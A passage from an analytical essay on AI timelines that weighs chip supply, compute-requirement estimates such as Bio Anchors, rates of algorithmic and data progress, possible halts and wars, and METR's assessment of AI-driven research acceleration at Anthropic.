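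The extreme case matters more than the middle one for a lower bound on timelines. If one developer or government controlled four fifths of the chips in the top row and used half of them for a single three-month training run, it could perform about 2 × 10³⁰ operations. Anyone confident that transformative AI requires a run of 10³¹ operations can therefore rule it out before 2030 based on chip supply alone. If it requires less than about 10²⁹, chip supply rules out very little. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and three more years of that growth from Nesov's figure for 2026 would bring it to 1.6 × 10²⁹ operations. There will probably be enough chips to continue the trend until the end of 2029.

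### A model of what happens when compute slows

A slowdown in computing growth could still delay AI without setting a hard limit. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, November 2025) estimates how long that delay could be.

Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, here training compute *C* times efficiency *A*. Efficiency improves as researchers run experiments, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find:

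growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

Here *E* is the computing power that developers spend on experiments, λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *E* grows at a steady rate, *A* eventually grows at λ/β times that rate, so for given values of λ and β, the pace of algorithmic progress depends entirely on how fast computing power grows.

The last step uses the fact that the time horizon and computing power both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. This fits the model only if the time horizon is proportional to some fixed power of effective compute. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If the growth rate of computing power halves, the time horizon's doubling time rises from seven months to fourteen.

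Suppose compute has been growing fourfold a year and efficiency 3.5-fold, so effective compute grows fourteenfold. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the compute available for both training and research grows more slowly. Under the model, the slowdown in research reduces efficiency growth to 1.9-fold a year, so effective compute grows less than fourfold.

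Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family has models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so differences in time horizon should come from compute alone. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in close to a straight line, with the same slope in both families, and this common slope accounted for 91% of the variation within them. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, but less so after they adjusted for how the larger Llama models were trained. They call the evidence consistent with the model behind the prediction but not decisive.

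If compute growth slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's projections of its own spending, AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability is projected to arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because the tasks AI can do that reliably are shorter to begin with, so more of the growth in task length has to happen after the slowdown.

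The result assumes that research labour, whether human or AI, doesn't limit progress. This excludes a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems do more and more of the research and progress speeds up without extra chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and add labour to the model in an appendix. If growth in labour slows along with growth in computing power, the forecast stays the same. But if AI supplies a fast-growing amount of research labour, the time horizon can keep growing quickly after growth in chip supply has slowed.

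In any case, the forecast now looks too slow. In the year after the paper appeared, the time horizon of the best models doubled about three times, or once every four months. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected roughly the same growth again. Growth in the time horizon therefore sped up without a matching rise in the growth of compute, which the paper's model doesn't allow. METR's new tasks may explain part of the jump. Even so, the best models have now reached a time horizon of a working week, which is only about two doublings short of a working month. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach a month in early 2028. For that to take until 2033, each doubling would have to take around three years.

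The model's date of 2033 can't serve as a lower bound, even for one-month tasks, though its prediction that scarcer chips would slow progress may still be correct.

### Why a slowdown around 2030 makes earlier years more likely

Growth in computing power will probably slow from about 2030. Epoch AI's analysis of lead times estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Buying ten thousand chips takes months, but a developer that wants hundreds of billions of dollars' worth needs new fabs. Investors are also likely to wait and see what one expansion earns before they pay for the next. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025, and it was growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but with the longer lead times it would take until about 2035.

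The leading developers have also been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the total in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their share can't grow much more, so to continue quadrupling they would need the whole industry's spending to more than double every year, starting from around $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already accelerating economic growth dramatically.

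If growth in computing power is expected to slow around 2030, transformative AI becomes less likely to arrive in the years after that, but the chance that it arrives earlier can go up. Each tenfold increase in effective compute is a chance to cross whatever threshold matters, and most of the increases in the next decade or so may come in its first few years.

If effective compute grew tenfold a year until the end of 2029 and then only doubled each year, there would be three tenfold increases in the next three years and only about 3.3 in the eleven years after that. Someone who gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2040 would give it about a 6% chance of arriving before 2030 if they spread the probability evenly over the years, but about 14% if they spread it evenly over the tenfold increases.

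The slowdown doesn't increase the number of chips available in 2029. It shifts probability towards the earlier years only for people who had fixed their estimate for the longer period without considering how growth would be distributed within it. Someone who had started from the growth expected by 2029 would keep that figure and lower their estimates for the 2030s. Their median arrival date would move later, but their probability of an early arrival would not change.

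The argument also depends on the slowdown coming late. If investors pulled back in 2027, effective compute would grow less before 2030, making an early arrival less likely. Orders for fabs, EUV machines and data centres over the next year would be useful evidence, since most projects that could add to supply by 2029 have to start by the end of 2027. Weak orders wouldn't be enough to rule out an early arrival, though, because even flat spending leads to 290 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2029.

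### Halts, export controls and war

Governments could limit computing power to much less than the fabs could supply. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how they might enforce a halt. They would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move every large cluster of AI chips into data centres that inspectors monitor, and track new chips from the fab onwards. They would also inspect one another and restrict research that makes training more efficient, though no such regime exists today.

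A successful halt would give the clearest available lower bound on when transformative AI could arrive, but only while the agreement lasted and only if existing models weren't already enough. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and states could never be sure that a rival had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore argues for stopping dangerous models before anyone trains them.

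New chips would be fairly easy to track because so few factories can make them. Chips that companies have already bought are harder to track. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a run of 10²⁷ operations takes at least 200,000 chips. That is less than 0.4% of the 53 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers will have sold by the end of 2026. To rule out a secret repeat of one of this year's largest runs, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the world's AI chips, including smuggled ones and those in military sites. Sales estimates with a 50% margin of error are far too imprecise for this. Inspectors would need records of individual chips and access to the buildings or, if they didn't trust the monitoring, proof that the chips were not powered.

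States enforcing a halt would also have to keep lowering the permitted amount of compute, because algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates that it does so by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. He thinks a halt of more than a few months would need some restrictions on research, which are harder to verify than the number of chips. States could interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the field, but this would not work if AI systems had taken over their work.

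Export controls have much less effect on global timelines, since they mostly change who gets the chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2. This gap might justify a lower bound for Chinese developers who rely on domestic chips, but not for the American companies that are ahead.

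A war over Taiwan could stop most AI chip production at once. Samsung and Intel couldn't quickly replace TSMC, and new fabs elsewhere would take years. The halt would be easy to verify. But chips already in data centres outside Taiwan would keep working. If production stopped at the end of 2026, a company with 15% of the stock could still use 30% of its share for a three-month training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations, more than ten times Nesov's estimate for the largest run so far. If production stopped a year later, the same shares would allow nearly 4 × 10²⁸.

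A war would therefore give a lower bound only if transformative AI needed considerably more compute than that, or if governments seized the chips for other purposes. The mere possibility of a war also does little to rule out an early arrival. Someone who gave war a 10% chance, and was certain it would prevent an early arrival, should lower a 30% estimate of early arrival only to 27%.

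## How much computing power would be needed

Chip supply will probably limit the largest training run of 2029 to about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, or ten times that if one developer controls most of the world's chips. This limit rules out transformative AI before 2030 only if training it requires more operations than that. Nobody has trained such a system, so researchers estimate the requirement indirectly, usually starting from the human brain.

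### From the brain to a training run

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating this. The most direct counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each passing 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

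A single H100 chip is faster than that at its peak, so hardware that can run a brain-sized computation is already common. The computing needed to find the right software by training is much harder to estimate.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computing it would take to train transformative AI. Her report, usually known as Bio Anchors, compared six hypotheses. According to Epoch AI, each one ties the requirement to a quantity from biology.

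The lifetime anchor is the computing that a brain does between birth and the age of 32, which is about 10²⁴ operations (10¹⁵ a second for about a billion seconds). Cotra's median for this anchor was around 10²⁸, because she expected the methods of 2020 to learn less efficiently than a child. The evolution anchor is the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons, most of it in tiny worms. She estimated this at about 10⁴¹ operations, though a later account by Scott Alexander gives 10⁴⁵. The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes, trained by a process that resembles evolution.

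The other three anchors assume a neural network that does about as much computing per second as the brain. Data from past machine learning projects suggest how many examples a network of that size needs. The amount of computing each example takes depends on the horizon, which is how long the network has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 explanation of the report on Astral Codex Ten, puts the total at about H × 10³⁰ operations, where H is the horizon in seconds. A one-day horizon gives roughly 10³⁵ operations, and a one-year horizon gives 3 × 10³⁷.

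All these figures assume the algorithms of 2020. The table shows how much algorithms would have to improve each year from 2020 for a training run to reach each anchor. It uses Nesov's estimates of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for the largest runs of 2026 and 2 × 10²⁹ for those of 2029.

| Anchor | Operations with 2020 algorithms | Yearly progress needed to reach it in 2026 | Yearly progress needed to reach it in 2029 |
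|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 1.4× | None |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 4.4× | 1.5× |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 12× | 2.9× |
| Neural network, one-day horizon | 10³⁵ | 21× | 4.3× |
| Neural network, one-year horizon | 3 × 10³⁷ | 53× | 8.1× |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200× | 20× |

This year's largest training runs have passed the lifetime anchor if algorithms have improved threefold a year, and the short-horizon anchor as well if they have improved sixfold a year. By 2029, threefold yearly progress would also be enough to reach the genome anchor, and tenfold yearly progress would be enough to reach every anchor except the evolution anchor.

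Models have passed the lifetime anchor without transforming the world, which is evidence that transformative AI requires more computing power than that, at least with the methods developers have used. Other evidence suggests that the higher anchors are too high. Models can now complete a week's software work after training runs of about 10²⁷ operations, so either algorithms have improved enormously since 2020, or models can learn long tasks from feedback on much shorter ones.

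The remaining range of possible compute requirements is very wide. Suppose someone thinks that enough computing power is all transformative AI takes, and that the requirement is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step between this year's largest training run and one a trillion times as large. Training runs should grow about 150-fold by 2029. Combined with threefold yearly progress in algorithms, that would raise effective compute about 4,000-fold and cover 30% of the range, so this person would put the probability of arrival by 2029 at 30%. With tenfold yearly progress, the probability would be 43%. To lower it to 5%, they would need a separate reason to believe that the requirement is near the top of the range.

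The anchors can't easily supply that reason, because most of them estimate how much computing would be *enough*. Repeating evolution would probably produce intelligence, but other ways may need far less computing. A later method also estimates a sufficient amount, using scaling laws to estimate when a model could imitate long passages of human work well enough to do the work itself. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* treats the result as an upper bound and shrinks it towards 10²⁵ operations, so that an estimate of 10³² becomes 10³⁰. A lower bound on the arrival date requires an estimate of the amount of computing below which transformative AI is impossible.

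### The parameter that Cotra got wrong

Cotra's original median was in the early 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model that added a feedback loop. Companies buy more computing power and improve their algorithms, which increases effective compute. AI can then do a larger share of the tasks in the economy and in research. This raises output and speeds up work on chips and algorithms, which increases effective compute again. Adding the loop moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

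Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains why even 2043 now looks late. Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about how fast spending would grow and chips would get cheaper. But they expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew about 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the roughly 30% Cotra expected. Raising effective compute by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, its estimate moved to 2030.

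Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study which found that the computing power needed to match a 2012 image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy.

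The report gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date that Alexander considers a typical median forecast today. A careful reader in 2020 could have used it to set a 10% lower bound at about that date. One weak parameter was enough to make that bound unreliable, partly because the model used single values for quantities that needed wide distributions. Sarma and colleagues note that the central estimates from models of this type now fall in the 2030s. They want independent researchers to challenge the models' assumptions as thoroughly as they would those of a climate model.

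### Why estimates run from 3 to 60 times a year

The best way to measure algorithmic progress would be to train models with old and new methods at several scales and compare them. This is extremely expensive at the scale of the largest models, so most researchers instead study models that companies have already released. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes two ways to do this.

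One way to measure how quickly training is becoming more efficient is to pick a level of ability and plot how much training compute successive models needed to reach it. With few models, a single pair can distort the slope. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold improvement were repeated every month, efficiency would improve 5¹²-fold in a year, or about 240 million times.

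The other is to fit an equation to many models at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 test scores from 179 models. They first put the models' abilities on a single scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and then assumed that

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *C* is ability, *F* is training compute, *k* is how much ability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Models in the same Llama family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them gives an estimate of *k*. The average across three families was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, every year.

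Because *k* is in the exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9. They also assumed that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, and didn't have enough data to test this.

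The range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites combines different kinds of progress. The 60 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) and is a weighted average of the trends at different levels of ability. The median of those trends is 16, and the post's overall guess for the following year is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

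Catch-up progress is the fall in the computing power needed to match an ability that some model already has. Developers can speed it up by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and took 3% of the compute. Distillation requires a model that already exists, so the date of the first transformative AI depends on progress at the frontier. A rate of 60 times a year is almost certainly too high for that progress.

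The low estimates are closer to one another than they should be. Whitfill and colleagues estimated about 3.5 times a year, and an earlier study led by Ho estimated 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three similar figures describe different things, because two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

Anson Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. His estimate is higher than many published ones partly because it includes post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning. He says the number might change from one day to the next.

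### A requirement 1,000 times out of reach

Suppose training transformative AI with 2026 methods would take 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training run of 2026. The table shows how much of that gap remains as algorithms improve.

| Algorithmic progress | After one year | After two years | After three years | After three years, if runs also grow fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 333 | 111 | 37 | 0.3 |
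| 10 times a year | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.008 |

At tenfold progress, a training run no larger than today's would be enough by the end of 2029, but at threefold progress it would still be 37 times too small. If training runs also keep growing at their recent rate, they will exceed the requirement before then in both cases.

Progress in methods also makes a limit on chips weaker evidence against an early arrival. In the extreme case, one developer could perform a run of 2 × 10³⁰ operations in 2029. If methods became three times as efficient each year for three years, that run would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³¹ operations with today's methods. If they became ten times as efficient each year, it would be equivalent to 2 × 10³³. To rule out an early arrival at the faster rate, a sceptic would have to be confident that transformative AI would need, with today's methods, well over a million times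 as much computing as this year's largest run.

### Algorithms that pay off at scale

These calculations assume that algorithmic progress simply happens every year, which is hard to reconcile with how little model designs seem to have changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2 and has a broadly similar design, but progress of 10 times a year would make it nearly a million times as efficient.

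Ho's earlier study estimated a total efficiency gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. If the gains had been independent, multiplying them would have made the modern model 21.7 times as efficient as an older design, but they overlapped, and it was only 7.9 times as efficient.

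They then compared the two designs at different scales. The older one was the LSTM, a common design for language models before 2017, and the newer was the Transformer, which underlies today's models. The Transformer's error fell faster as compute rose. If error falls in proportion to *C*^−β for the old design and *C*^−α for the new one, where *C* is now training compute, the saving from switching grows in proportion to

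*C*^(1 − β/α)

For example, if β is three quarters of α, the saving grows tenfold whenever compute grows 10,000-fold. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. The advantage was 352-fold when extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, even with the early Transformers' poor balance between model size and training data. Correcting that balance added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes accounted for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain the team could reconstruct.

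*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives the more usual view that progress has come mostly from many small improvements that add up. Gundlach attributes much of it to a few old discoveries that became more valuable as companies trained larger models. If Gundlach is right, the measured rate of progress depends on which models are used for comparison. A series of ever larger Transformers with one extra improvement gets 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers of the same size.

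Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from the same research to estimate how much this matters. With the actual growth in training runs, efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 (3.5 times a year). If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, it would have risen only 155-fold (1.9 times a year). Almost all of that smaller gain came from the switch to Transformers, so later progress at that scale was much slower.

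The experiments were tiny. The LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, and the conclusions about 2023 extrapolate the curves by about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in either slope would change the result a lot. The study also left out reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the recent gains.

Even if the result is right, it does little to rule out transformative AI before 2029 while training runs keep growing, because gains that depend on scale will keep arriving. It matters much more if a war or an international agreement stops that growth. Algorithmic progress would then slow too, and a limit on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* supports this with a survey of past algorithmic advances. The largest ones needed a lot of computing power to develop and test, so researchers couldn't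 have found them through small experiments alone.

Forethought points out, however, that if each scale has its own useful algorithms, past progress is a weaker guide to what researchers will find at scales they have only just reached. They might find fewer improvements than before, or many more. This uncertainty makes it harder to set a lower bound with high confidence.

### Running out of data and tasks

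Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested this by taking a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, training models on different combinations, and scoring them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

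In 2019 the training text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, and totaled about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words). By 2025 the collections drew on the whole web, and a classifier picked out the text most likely to improve a model. But most of the newer collections are selections from the same archive, and developers can select from a fixed archive only a limited number of times. Larger models may also gain less from strict selection, because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text and repeating the same good text harms them more.

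The shortage could get worse as models grow. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) argues that their need for data rises with their total number of parameters, so this design makes data run out sooner. Developers can generate artificial text, but the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment didn't test how well that works. If it works badly, pretraining could slow a lot before 2030.

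AI could keep improving even if pretraining slowed. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months improved its models only through post-training and more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. This takes less new text than pretraining, but it requires environments, which are sets of tasks with a way to score the results. The model must also already succeed some of the time, or there is no success to reinforce.

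Environments may therefore become the next shortage. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes the quantity of data from its quality and coverage (whether the data includes the skills a job requires). Coverage looks like the most serious problem for AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but few records of how good researchers choose what to work on. If skills learned in one environment carry over poorly to others, companies may have to build environments for most parts of a researcher's job, or record researchers at work.

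The quality of training data could also become harder to improve. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult work, which can make the data as good as the best people's work. To improve the data further, AI has to produce better examples than any it has seen. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Forethought's case for rapid automation of the wider economy also assumes that AI will first discover much more efficient ways to learn.

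Before 2030, a shortage of environments is the more plausible constraint, since building them for thousands of jobs takes time. It would delay AI that does most jobs more than AI that only does research. But nobody knows how many environments either would need, so we can't yet use the shortage to estimate a date. Developers also have plenty of money to spend on the problem. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data, including environments.

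### What measurement would support a lower bound

One useful finding would be that models trained with each year's best methods, always with the same amount of computing, did not improve from year to year. Better algorithms would then lower the computing requirement only through larger training runs.

Nobody has found this, though the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment comes closest to the right test. In it, recipes and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year at fixed scale, or 15-fold over six years. That is much slower than 3-fold a year, but not zero. The experiment used about a hundred-millionth of the computing power of this year's largest runs, and it left out reinforcement learning, artificial data and whatever companies keep secret.

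Comparisons of released models suggest the same at larger scales. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, from which Epoch AI estimates software progress of 2 to 5 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. These comparisons may overstate progress, because a newer model may have learned from the outputs of a larger one, and the usual estimates of its training compute leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

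A finding of no progress at fixed scale would not rule out transformative AI on its own, because training runs could still grow. If methods stopped improving today, the extreme run of 2029 would be about 1,500 times as large as this year's largest. If methods improved by 1.57 times a year, that run would be equivalent to one nearly 6,000 times as large. A sceptic would also need evidence that transformative AI requires more compute than that, such as a curve showing that performance on open-ended research rises very slowly as compute increases. METR found that models' evaluation designs weren't useful, which indicates their current level on one such task but not how fast they improve with scale.

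To fill some of the gaps in the evidence, Epoch AI suggests repeating Gundlach's tests with much more computing power, measuring progress in post-training, and finding out how much researchers achieve when they are short of computing power. AI companies may already know some of the answers.

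## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

People did almost all the research behind past algorithmic progress, whether that progress was 3x or 10x a year. If AI systems now do a large share of the research, algorithms could improve faster than they ever have, and a lower bound on the arrival date of transformative AI that extends a past trend would be too late. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Results that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published about their own research suggest a much smaller effect.

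### What a doubling would require

Researchers improve algorithms by thinking of ideas, writing code to try them out and running experiments on chips. A formula by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies to Anthropic, combines labour with experiment compute:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *E*^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, from people and AI together, and *E* is experiment compute. Doubling both doubles the speed, but doubling labour alone raises it by 46%, because there isn't enough compute to test the extra ideas right away.

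Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explains that an uplift of 4 would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings. Hiring four times as many people would be worth less, because they would have to coordinate. In spring 2026, Greenblatt thought an uplift of 4 was very unlikely.

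In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who had no part in METR's study of Anthropic, calculates how much faster algorithms must improve for the overall pace of AI progress to double. Suppose training compute normally grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve tenfold, so effective compute grows 50-fold. At twice the pace, effective compute would grow 50 × 50, or 2,500-fold, in a year. If training compute still grew only fivefold, algorithms would have to improve 500-fold, which is 2.7 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how large the speed-up is or how much of it comes from AI.

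She then gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. If experiment compute stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so the uplift is 4 to 9. Greenblatt's weights would make it 3.5 to 7.

That is the uplift needed when progress first doubles. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to supply more and more labour to keep progress at its new speed. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift would have to be around 10, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

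Small differences in the overall speed-up change the result a lot. The table shows the result for other speed-ups, using the same growth rates and equal weights.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift needed at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 19 |

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did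 not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become about twice as fast, but it would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

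When METR included models from all developers, the estimated speed-up fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make part of its apparent acceleration an artefact. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The choice of which models to include greatly affects the implied labour uplift, since an uplift of less than 3 would be enough to produce a speed-up of 1.4.

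Including recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and no lasting change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) That reading is much harder to defend once the internal models are included. Public benchmarks can therefore fail to show an acceleration for months.

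METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but says other factors probably mattered when the pace first picked up in late 2025. This guess is much less certain than the measurement, and its justification isn't public. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work.

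METR, an independent evaluator, saw the redacted evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions, so that evidence deserves some weight. But METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders have a fairly good measurement showing that something sped up at Anthropic, and an expert guess about why.

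### Anthropic's own assurances

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any of the company's less capable models, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the private evidence behind that argument: tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

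The survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, as METR (2026) explained in its original review. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and the framing made it hard for staff to give calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. More fundamentally, the argument focused on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

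METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that Anthropic hadn't given. By the time of the review, METR had run its own tests on the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key field. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have rejected the conclusion.

In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

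The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it as a warning threshold in its safety policy. The company crosses the threshold when its overall rate of progress is twice the fastest it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing to investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

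In spring 2026, a sceptic could have cited the February report as evidence that AI was not yet automating research. By November, even the company's filing gave that view much less support.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains than the AECI figures imply. In informal Slack polls, they used emoji to say how much the latest model had sped up their work, and by October 2026 the reported figure had reached 12. This is close to Cotra's 10, but people are bad at judging how fast they would have worked without AI.

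In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI was making them faster, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. For ten developers from the first trial, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, and for 47 new recruits they took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the results unreliable because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it, probably the ones where AI helped most. The true gains were therefore probably larger, by an unknown amount,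 and such trials get harder to run as AI gets more useful.

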